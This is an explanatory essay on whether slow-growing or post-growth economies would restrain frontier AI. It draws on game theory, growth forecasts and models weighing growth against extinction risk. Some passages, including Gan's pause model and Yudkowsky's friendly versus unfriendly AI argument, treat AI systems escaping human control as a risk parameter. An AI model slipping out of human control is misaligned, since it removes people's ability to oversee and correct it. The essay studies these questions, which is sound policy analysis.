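# Low-growth economies and restraint on frontier AI under competition

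## What would it mean for a low-growth economy to hold back frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of training stronger ones. A model that counts as frontier AI one year is often an ordinary product the next. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and few companies can afford enough of it to compete.

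Restraint means deliberately not developing frontier AI, or developing it more slowly than one could. Its advocates mostly argue that developers cannot yet reliably control very capable systems, and that a slower pace would give safety research and law time to catch up. Critics argue that a country that holds back might forgo income, medicines and military strength, and that its rivals would carry on regardless.

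Economic growth is the yearly rise in a country's output of goods and services (its gross domestic product, or GDP), adjusted for inflation. Low growth could make a society either more or less willing to hold back frontier AI, whose backers promise growth. A society that has learned to live without growth might find it easy to pass up the technology, while one that still wants growth and cannot get it might find the promise very hard to refuse.

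### Building AI, using it and paying for it

"Slowing down AI" can mean that a country stops training stronger models, stops using the models it already has, or stops investing in any AI. Only a halt or slowdown in training is restraint. A hospital in Lisbon that drafts its discharge letters with an American model is using AI without developing it, and a ministry that keeps chatbots out of schools does not delay the training of new models.

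The distinction matters because much of the near-term economic gain comes from using AI. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. There is a lot of room for use to grow, since fewer than 10% of individuals use AI every day and most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise their work around it. A country that trains no models could still get part of this gain. It is harder to say how much of the gain would remain if training stopped worldwide, since some firms may be waiting for better models before they change how they work.

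Investment is also a separate matter, because money crosses borders. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Norwegians help finance frontier AI that is trained abroad. Japanese firms also spend on AI, although Japan has no developer at the frontier. Xinhua's *Japan's Q3 real GDP shrinks 0.1 pct* (2026) reports preliminary figures in which business investment rose while the economy as a whole shrank slightly. A Japanese official attributed the rise to demand for labour-saving equipment, digitalisation and AI-related technology.

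### Stagnation, and economies designed to do without growth

A low-growth economy is a rich economy whose real output grows by about 2% a year or less. The term covers both chosen and unchosen slow growth, which are very different situations.

Stagnation is low or no growth in an economy whose institutions still rely on growth. Japan is the usual example. Its output grew by an average of 0.5% a year between 2008 and 2017, according to figures in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and successive governments kept trying to raise the rate. A stagnant economy still has growth dependencies, which are arrangements, such as pension systems, that work badly unless the economy grows. It also has growth imperatives, which are mechanisms that force firms, households or states to pursue growth or suffer serious loss. For example, a firm faces a growth imperative when its competitors cut their costs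 every year.

A steady-state economy holds its use of energy and materials at a sustainable level, whatever happens to GDP. Herman Daly, the American economist who gave the idea its modern form, proposed that governments auction a fixed quantity of rights to extract natural resources. Under such a cap, the output of software or nursing could keep rising as long as total resource use did not.

Degrowth goes further and calls for a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries to cut environmental damage and inequality. Under a degrowth programme, a parliament might phase out private jets and shrink the beef industry while shortening the working week and expanding public transport. A recession is not degrowth, even if output falls by the same amount, because it is unplanned and usually hurts the poorest people most.

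Post-growth is the umbrella term for approaches that drop GDP growth as a goal, including steady-state economics and degrowth. In *Post-growth*, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) also include "Doughnut" economics, whose goal is to meet everyone's basic needs without overshooting the planet's ecological limits. Amsterdam adopted the Doughnut as a guide for city policy in 2020. Kallis and colleagues treat lower GDP as a probable result of using fewer resources, and as something an economy should be able to withstand, rather than as the goal people often take it to be.

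None of these programmes restrains AI by definition. A steady-state country with a fixed electricity budget could give a large share of it to data centres and cut back on something else. Kallis and colleagues find that all the post-growth approaches would shrink the less necessary and more damaging kinds of production and expand the beneficial kinds, so somebody would have to decide which kind frontier AI is. People who expect it to cure diseases and people who expect it to cause a catastrophe could both call themselves post-growth economists.

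No national government is carrying out a post-growth programme, and Amsterdam is a city in a country whose government still wants growth. The evidence has to come from stagnating economies, mathematical models of economies without growth, and comparisons with other technologies that states have tried to limit. Each has an obvious weakness. Japan's troubles may come from institutions that a post-growth society would have replaced, so they could make life without growth look harder than it needs to be. Models can make it look too easy, because a modeller can simply assume that the new institutions exist. Kallis and colleagues, who are leading proponents of post-growth as well as reviewers of the field, count the politics of the transition among the field's open questions.

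### How slowly rich countries grow

In the 1960s European economies grew by more than 5% a year on average, as they rebuilt after the war and caught up with American technology. By the 2020s the European Union's average had fallen to a little over 1%. The European Commission's *Autumn 2026 Economic Forecast shows continued growth amid higher inflation* (2026) projects EU growth of 1.4% in 2026 and 2027 and 1.5% in 2028. At 1.4% a year an economy takes about 50 years to double in size, compared with 14 years at 5%.

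The International Monetary Fund's April 2026 figures allow a comparison across countries, in per cent a year:

| Economy | Average, 2008–17 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2031 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All advanced economies | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| United States | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| European Union | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
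| South Korea | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Taiwan | 2.9 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| China | 8.3 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The first column begins with the 2008 financial crisis, which lowered average growth in most rich countries, so the slightly higher numbers to its right don't show that the long slowdown has reversed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, shows that a rich economy can still grow very fast for a few years when world demand for its products is strong.

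The United States is a borderline case. *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (CRFB, 2026) summarizes projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's own forecaster. Its publisher, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, campaigns for smaller deficits. The CBO expects growth of 2.2% in 2026, helped somewhat by tax cuts and other stimulus, and 1.8% a year after that. The IMF has since become more optimistic about the near term. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports an October forecast of 2.3% for both 2026 and 2027.

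Part of that strength comes from AI. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF credits the AI boom with offsetting much higher oil and gas prices, and the forecast assumes that the boom will moderate. So whether the United States counts as a low-growth economy depends partly on how much frontier AI it builds, and a government that imposed restraint could push growth further below the threshold.

China's growth is slowing from a much higher rate. Its economy grew by 4.6% over the first three quarters of 2026, according to the official statistics in Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). That met the government's target of 4.5 to 5.0%, which AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* describes as the lowest in decades. China is poorer than Japan or Germany and is growing faster than 2%, so it is not a low-growth economy in the sense above. But its government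 built its plans around 8% growth and must now manage with roughly half that, so it may feel some of the same pressures.

### Who has a frontier developer to restrain

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by those from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models may understate the gap.

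The gap gives a rough estimate of catch-up time, the time a trailing developer needs to reach the level at which the leader has stopped. Catch-up time can be shorter than the gap if the follower learns from the leader's published research and model outputs, or longer if the follower runs short of chips. Still, with a gap of months, the United States would not stay ahead for very long if it halted and China did not.

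Demand for hardware follows the same pattern. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to the IMF forecast that Kurtenbach describes.

Most low-growth countries have no frontier developer to restrain. Restraint means developing less than one could, so Italy's lack of frontier models is not evidence of restraint. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its owner is in California. The EU as a whole has the money and engineers to try to build frontier models, so deciding not to try would be a kind of restraint, though it would only remove a possible future competitor and would not restrain the current ones.

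For the United States, the question is whether a country near the edge of low growth would stop or slow companies that lead the world in AI. For China, it is whether a country whose growth is fast but slowing would give up trying to catch up with those companies. Other countries have to decide how much AI to use, whether to host data centres, and what pressure to put on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Netherlands, where the economy is growing by little more than 1% a year, could apply significant pressure because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips.

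### Racing and restraint as a game

Suppose two governments, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing, which here means developing frontier AI as fast as possible. Restraint is unilateral when one country holds back whatever its rivals do, and mutual when rivals hold back on condition that each does the same. A country defects when it resumes or speeds up frontier development while others hold back, or after promising to hold back. A simple game theory model of this choice has four outcomes. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. Higher numbers are better, and all the numbers are illustrative.

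In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would most like to race alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Trust does not help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

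The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off and catch a hare alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma in how the governments rank their two best outcomes:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers restraint if B restrains (4 against 3) and racing if B races (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the governments reach depends on how confident each is that the other will restrain. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better for A when *p* is above one half. If falling behind would be a disaster, worth −2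 to A instead of 1, *p* must be above 80% for restraint to be better. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for A at every value of *p*.

Which game describes frontier AI depends largely on what one thinks would happen to a lone winner. Someone who expects the winner to gain a lasting economic and military lead will see a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own systems, or to start a war by trying to use them, will see a stag hunt. The two governments may also disagree about which game they are in. If either sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and a rival that knows this will race too. Unilateral restraint is harder still, because A would have to prefer holding back alone to a race between both, and it doesn't in either table.

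Growth affects the stag hunt through the payoff from racing while the rival holds back. A stagnating government with pensions to pay might value the extra output enough to raise that payoff from 3 to 5, which would turn its choice into a prisoner's dilemma. A society that had dropped growth as a goal might lower the payoff to 2, and the confidence it needs that its rival will hold back would fall from one half to one third. But if it still feared falling behind as a disaster worth −2, it would need to be more than two-thirds sure. Much of that fear is military, and losing interest in GDP would not remove the military part.

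## How much growth would be given up, and when would safety be worth it?

Estimates of AI's effect on growth range from a few tenths of a percentage point a year to output doubling every few years. Official estimates are near the bottom of that range. The IMF estimates that AI adoption could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026, according to Republic World's *IMF Flags Resilient 2026 Outlook Despite Trade Headwinds, Bets on AI Boom*. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a briefing note for EU finance ministers, cites IMF research in which Europe's productivity rises by about 1% over five years, or 0.2% a year. It also describes an optimistic IMF simulation in which AI makes world GDP almost 4% higher after ten years, or about 0.4 points a year. The OECD's range of 0.2 to 0.6 points is similar.

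*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the modest scenarios with "explosive" ones, in which AI replaces human labour and speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If that raised growth to 10% a year, output would be 17 times as large after 30 years.

Expectations about future AI explain much of the gap. People who forecast explosive growth expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and expect it to improve itself. O'Neill and colleagues point out that most economists do not expect AGI, and the low estimates count only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4, released in 2023.

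Economists also disagree about how far even very capable AI could speed up a whole economy. Suppose that making a product takes 100 hours of work and AI learns to do 60 of them at almost no cost. Output per hour of human work rises 2.5-fold. After that, it rises further only if AI takes over some of the other 40 hours, however much better AI gets at the first 60. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a report on an IMF workshop, concludes for this reason that the share of tasks AI takes over will probably matter more for growth than how well it does each one. Electricity shortages and jobs that require a person to be physically present could limit growth in the same way.

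AI that does research could have the opposite effect. Better AI finds ideas faster, including ideas for improving AI, and growth explodes if this feedback loop outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Barhoumi and colleagues treat an explosion as possible but not inevitable.

### What a halt would cost

The IMF workshop compared two five-year scenarios. Both assume that by the early 2030s AI can do a wide range of mental and physical work. In the baseline scenario, regulation, public resistance and shortages of power and skills slow adoption. In the "runaway" scenario, adoption meets little friction and output grows faster. Frontier AI advances equally in both, so the difference in output comes from adoption and does not measure how much output would be lost by halting training.

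The growth given up in a halt is the difference between growth with ever-better models and growth from spreading the models that already exist. The low estimates of growth from AI come closest to what would survive a halt, because they count only what recent models can do. They may even understate it, because a country that stopped training now would be spreading much better tools than the forecasters had in mind. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test of general ability on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, and today's models are stronger still.

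A halt would give up the growth that only stronger models could bring. That could be close to nothing if bottlenecks are the main limit on growth, or most of a growth explosion if AGI is near. The loss would probably start small, since firms would need years to absorb the models they already have, and grow with every year the halt lasted. The United States would lose some growth at once, because building data centres is part of its current growth. The EU could decide against building frontier models and lose little as long as American and Chinese companies kept selling it access, although the note for finance ministers warns that losing access could raise European costs sharply.

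Growth without AI may also weaken. The World Bank (2026) expects the long slowdown in the world economy's potential growth to continue.

### Trading growth against a chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones modelled the trade between growth and safety in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures here follow the working-paper version, Jones (2023). Jones gives a person who consumes an amount *c* each year a yearly wellbeing, or utility, of

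*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ)

where γ (gamma) is the curvature, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Death counts as zero, and the constant *ū* sets how good it is to be alive.

Jones bases *ū* on the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. That is about $250,000 for each remaining year of life, or six times average yearly consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1, utility is 6 + log *c* with a curvature of 1 and 7 − 1/*c* with a curvature of 2. With a curvature of 2, utility is already 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich people become.

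In the simplest version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as

growth rate ≥ yearly risk × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. That multiple is 6 today, and 10% is more than 1% × 6, so society should start. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and society should stop when the multiple reaches 10.

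With a curvature of 1 (log utility), the multiple rises so slowly that people become 55 times richer before they stop. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is one in three. With a curvature of 2, they stop after four and a half years, by which time they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all with either curvature. Jones made up both yearly risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so the model cannot be used to decide whether to stop AI today.

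A fuller version replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each of three payoffs from AI.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
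| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gets a similar result in a model where the danger grows with consumption. Whenever the curvature is above 1, the model's planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Longer lives change the answer because they don't lose value in the way extra consumption does. A lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction both make a person more likely to be alive next year, so one can offset the other. If AI halved the death rate, a society with a curvature of 2 should accept a 29% chance of extinction, about six times the risk it should accept for growth alone. The acceptable risk is higher still when the future gets more weight, and it exceeds 90% in one variant with very little discounting.

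There are good reasons to doubt these high figures. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives also make the population grow faster, and the model counts the extra people as a benefit. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of at most 50%. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse because it also ends all future generations. Finally, the halved death rate is an assumption. If specialised medical AI could achieve much of that reduction without stronger general models, the acceptable risk would fall towards the figures in the first column.

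### Thirty years at 1% or 3%

The same method works for a less dramatic choice. Suppose a country can grow by 1% a year for 30 years without stronger AI, or by 3% a year with it. Its output ends up at 1.35 or 2.43 times today's level. Assume that:

- consumption rises in step with output, and everyone shares equally in it
- population and lifespans are the same on both paths
- living standards stay at their year-30 level for good, and only that level counts
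- death counts as zero, and a year of life today is worth six years' consumption
- the fast path carries a single chance *δ* of killing everyone at the start, and the slow path carries none

The two paths are equally good when (1 − *δ*) × *u*(2.43) = *u*(1.35). With a curvature of 1, the utilities are 6.887 and 6.299, so *δ* = 1 − 6.299/6.887, or 8.5%. With a curvature of 2, they are 6.588 and 6.258, so *δ* is 5.0%. The fast path is better only when the risk is below the break-even level. The next table repeats the calculation for other growth rates, compared with a safe path of 1%.

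| Growth with stronger AI | Output after 30 years (today = 1) | Break-even risk, curvature 1 | Break-even risk, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1.47 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 2.43 | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 17.4 | 29% | 9.9% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 10.6% |

Assuming that only the final level counts favours the fast path, because people on that path are not much richer for the first decade. If one instead counts each of the 30 years equally and nothing after them, the break-even risks for 3% growth fall to 4.6% and 3.2%.

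The growth gain in the top row is 0.3 points, about what the official estimates suggest, and it justifies a risk of only about 1%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

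Slow growth makes the gamble more attractive, because a stagnating country has less growth of its own to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from AI. In Jones's fuller model, an economy without AI grows by 2% a year. Lowering that to 0.5%, Japan's average after 2008, raises the acceptable risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to 9.3% at a curvature of 2, and from 1.9% to 4.5% at a curvature of 3.

A post-growth society might reason differently even if its output grew just as slowly. Post-growth economists argue that once people's needs are met, more income does little for their wellbeing. In Jones's terms, they believe the utility of consumption is strongly curved, which lowers the acceptable risk. But a society that didn't value extra consumption could still want longer lives, so the promise of medical advances would tempt it about as much as any other society.

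### Does a stagnant society stay in danger for longer?

The slow path has its own risks, which the analysis so far has left out. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases threaten people whether or not anyone builds stronger AI, and growth may affect how well societies deal with them.

Jones explored the link between wealth and caution in an earlier article, *Life and Growth* (2016). In its simplest model, which appears in a 2013 draft, each generation decides whether to do research, which usually makes people richer but occasionally kills them. Suppose a discovery raises consumption by 2% and carries a 0.25% risk of disaster. With a curvature of 2, a society as rich as today's United States should keep doing research until it is about 28% richer and then stop. With any curvature of 1 or more, a growing society eventually reaches a point where it should stop. In a more detailed model, researchers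 can also look for ideas that save lives. Growth in consumption then never stops, but it might slow, for example from 4% to 1% a year, as scientists move into safety and medicine.

On this account, a society's caution depends on how rich it is, and its growth rate matters only because growth makes people richer. Japan is already rich enough to be careful, but if it stops getting richer, its willingness to pay for safety stops rising too.

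The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund focused on AI, argue against stagnation in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They start from the hazard rate, the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe in a given year. If technology stands still, the hazard rate stays constant. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero.

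In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, better technology allows more consumption but also makes the world more dangerous. A planner can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption. A poor society gives up nothing, so the danger rises as it develops. Past a certain level of wealth, it gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the danger falls. They call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution. If the curvature of utility is above 1, the danger falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely.

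In a simulation of the model with growth of 2% a year, a curvature of 1.5 and a present hazard rate of 0.1%, the danger peaks about 25 years from now and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Halving growth to 1% would double the time spent at each level of technology, including the most dangerous ones, and cut the chance of survival to 42% at most.

That is a striking penalty for slow growth, but three things weaken it as an argument about low-growth countries. The model's society is all of humanity. Italy's stagnation does not hold back the world's technology, and Italians face the world's dangers however fast their own economy grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also picked some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see. And the planner always chooses the right amount of safety, which real governments may not do.

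Safety might also improve for reasons that have little to do with wealth. A country could keep developing vaccines and negotiating arms control while its total output stayed flat. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves at its own pace, however fast other technology advances. In that example, speeding up other technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero.

### When the growth technology is the danger

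The case against stagnation assumes that the danger comes from living with a given level of technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. But the danger from frontier AI may come mainly from the step to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet understands. They call this transition risk.

Suppose each of the next five generations of models carries a 1% chance of catastrophe when developers first build it. Building all five carries a total risk of 4.9%, whether it takes five years or 25. Stopping for good after the second limits the risk to 2%. A slower pace helps only if it makes each step safer, for instance by giving researchers time to study one model before training the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that complete stagnation is the safest path if risk comes only from development.

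They still find that faster growth can reduce transition risk in a society that is going to take every step anyway. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, which gives the planner reason to spend more on safety then, and the society also gets through each stage sooner. But in their model, one safety effort protects against every experiment under way at the time, as monitoring sewage for new diseases would, unlike protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy. They acknowledge that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

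In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. In *Strategy* (2026), the business blog 2PM quotes an important condition from the paper. If doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the yearly danger, faster growth raises transition risk, and the safest growth rate may be modest, though still above zero if there is any state risk.

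The claim that stagnation prolongs danger holds for existing risks that growth would help to remove, but not for risks that the growth technology itself would create. For frontier AI, the two kinds of risk have to be weighed against each other. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting 50 years carries a risk of about 4.9%. Even on the generous assumption that stronger AI would end all of that danger at once, building it now would lower the total risk only if the chance of an AI catastrophe were below 4.9%. The threshold is lower in the simulation, where a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-off risk of 1.1% from whatever produced the leap would cancel the gain.

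Holding back frontier AI is also much narrower than stagnation, because medicine, clean energy and existing AI could all keep improving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results concern speeding up or slowing down all technology together. They accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging dangerous work on pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

### How fast to go

A delay gives up much less output than a permanent halt. If stronger AI would raise growth from 1% to 3%, postponing it by a year makes output about 1.9% lower from then on. Under the assumptions of the 30-year example, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points with a curvature of 1, or 0.1 points with a curvature of 2. The reduction would have to be larger if stronger AI also had medical benefits. If it would halve a death rate of 1% a year, for example,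 an extra 0.5% of the population would die during a year's delay.

Whether a delay lowers the risk depends on what people learn or build in the meantime. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study a society that gradually learns about a technology's harms. According to Jones's summary, they find that adopting it later can be best if some of the harm is irreversible. Imagine a technology with an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing permanent harm worth −30. Adopting it today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If waiting a year would reveal which kind it is but reduce the benefit by 5%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6 on average. If society could easily undo the harm, it could adopt the technology at once and withdraw it if necessary.

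Sometimes people learn about a technology only by using it, and sometimes they learn by waiting for news. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in a model where a regulator oversees a company. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares too much about the gains or too little about the harms. The best policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up the technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. Whatever the company knows or wants, the limit guarantees at least as good a worst-case result as any other rule in the model. The company goes slower than the limit only when waiting for news is valuable, and society benefits from that caution too. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway. The result requires a regulator that can see how far the company has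 scaled up the technology and can enforce the cap.

A delay can also be used to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its compute between customers, stronger models and safety research. The numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed in the model, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. The laboratory can instead put all its compute into safety research for some months and then develop the same models on a delayed schedule. Its compute quadruples every year, so after a year's delay it can match the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves more for safety research.

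Nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan's plan must stay within two limits, a ceiling on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. At the lowest productivity that lets it meet both, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. At the productivity Gan infers from the forecasters' judgments, seven and a half months of safety work would meet both limits, and customers would lose 4.1% of that value.

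When to pause is a separate question from how long to pause. A month's pause is worthwhile if the safety work done that month removes more danger than existing models pose in the meantime. Gan credits this test partly to a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which divides development into phases and finds that a later pause can be worth more than an early one. Researchers may learn more later, when the models they study resemble the dangerous ones. But a late pause does not reduce the risks a laboratory has already run, and Gan's risk ceiling may require an earlier one.

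Gan's cautious case still leaves an 8% risk. In Jones's model, with a utility curvature of 2, that is too much risk to take for 10% growth unless AI also makes people live much longer.

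## Would an economy with slow growth, or no growth goal, develop AI more safely?

A slow-growing economy might develop AI more safely even if nobody deliberately held back. Some AI safety researchers have argued that slow growth, wanted or not, delays dangerous AI and leaves more time to prepare for it. Post-growth economists argue that a society without a growth goal would lose its motive to race. A country that stagnates while still seeking growth could benefit from the delay but would keep its motive to race.

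### Buying time

The argument about time comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. FAI is "friendly AI", his term for very powerful AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for people. He had always thought of growth as a huge benefit, but he had begun to wonder whether the stagnation of rich countries was good news. His argument has four premises:

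1. The future depends mostly on whether someone builds friendly AI before someone else builds the unfriendly kind.
2. Friendly AI needs a deep theory, above all of how a system could keep improving itself without changing its goals. Each insight builds on earlier ones, so the work takes many years in sequence.
3. Developers can put together unfriendly AI from many separate pieces and use computing power to make up for what they don't understand. That work spreads more easily over many people.
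4. Growth pays for more researchers and more computing power, which speeds up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.

Suppose safety needs ten insights that must come one after another, each taking three years however many people work on it, while unfriendly AI needs 3,000 researcher-years of work that can be done in any order. With 100 people working on unfriendly AI, both projects take 30 years. If growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields, unfriendly AI takes 15 years and safety still takes 30.

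Yudkowsky asked whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to make the economy grow faster. He did not propose slowing it on purpose, which he thought would achieve little and could be risky.

A commenter on the post, mwengler, objected that slowing everything equally only postpones the result. Another commenter, Wei Dai, gave an example that helps show when this is true. In it, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world starts by doing 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. On the same assumptions, 3% growth gives 47 years and 1% gives 70. Whatever the growth rate, safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units when unfriendly AI arrives. Slow growth gives people longer to notice the problem and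 move money into safety, but if they don't use that time, it only delays unfriendly AI.

Delay therefore has no automatic benefit without the premise about sequence. Katja Grace (2013), in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, argued that growth instead speeds up work that must be done in sequence. If the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools and a self-driving car might reach each insight in two years instead of three, so ten successive insights would take 20 years instead of 30. This holds for growth that makes researchers more productive, but growth also attracts more people and money into a promising field, as Yudkowsky feared.

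It is also unclear whether safety work is more sequential. A reply to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* (2020) recommends an interview in which Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, appears to reject the idea. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and many teams can run those at once. In 2013, Yudkowsky expected safety to require a kind of mathematical theory that fits his premise better than these experiments do.

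Christiano had also criticised the original post. He split the argument into five claims, gave none of them more than an even chance, and put the chance of all five being true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable if divided into enough steps. He merged some of the claims and gave the rest odds of between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour. Converting his odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives the argument a roughly 50 to 65% chance of being true.

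Christiano's argument for growth is more useful than either probability. He argues that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as improving education and government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world therefore has fewer wars before it reaches any given technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later argument about state risk has the same structure. But the benefit may come too late to matter for AI. A questioner in the forum discussion *Existential risk and economic growth* noted that the graphs in a paper on the subject covered hundreds of years, while debates about AI usually concern the next 20 to 100. In those graphs, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first century.

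The cause of slow growth may matter more than the rate. An ageing country at peace and a country in a trade war could both grow by 1% a year but treat AI very differently. A commenter called Kawoomba pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow both economies while speeding up research with military uses. Another expected a society with too little growth to become bitter and cutthroat, which is a bad setting for careful work on a dangerous technology. A third thought that prosperous societies spend proportionally more on things that bring no quick return, including AI safety. If so, in a stagnant economy, spending on safety could fall before spending on better models.

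### Fast AI in slow economies

Kawoomba also argued that research is such a small part of world output that almost any other influence on it could outweigh the effect of growth. Yudkowsky agreed. Another commenter added that computing was an exception to the general stagnation.

The record since then supports them. O'Neill and colleagues calculate that the compute used to train frontier models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, or grew nearly fivefold every year. Private investment in AI grew 36% a year between 2013 and 2024, doubling about every 27 months. Advanced economies grew an average of only 1.3% a year between 2008 and 2017. China's economy grew about five times as fast as America's in that decade, but American companies still led in AI.

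Wei Dai's example shows how little a general slowdown would have achieved. If work on unfriendly AI grew as fast as training compute did, it would reach 1,000 units in less than four years instead of several decades. If a fall in GDP growth from 3% to 1% then slowed the growth of that work by the same amount, it would delay the result by about two weeks.

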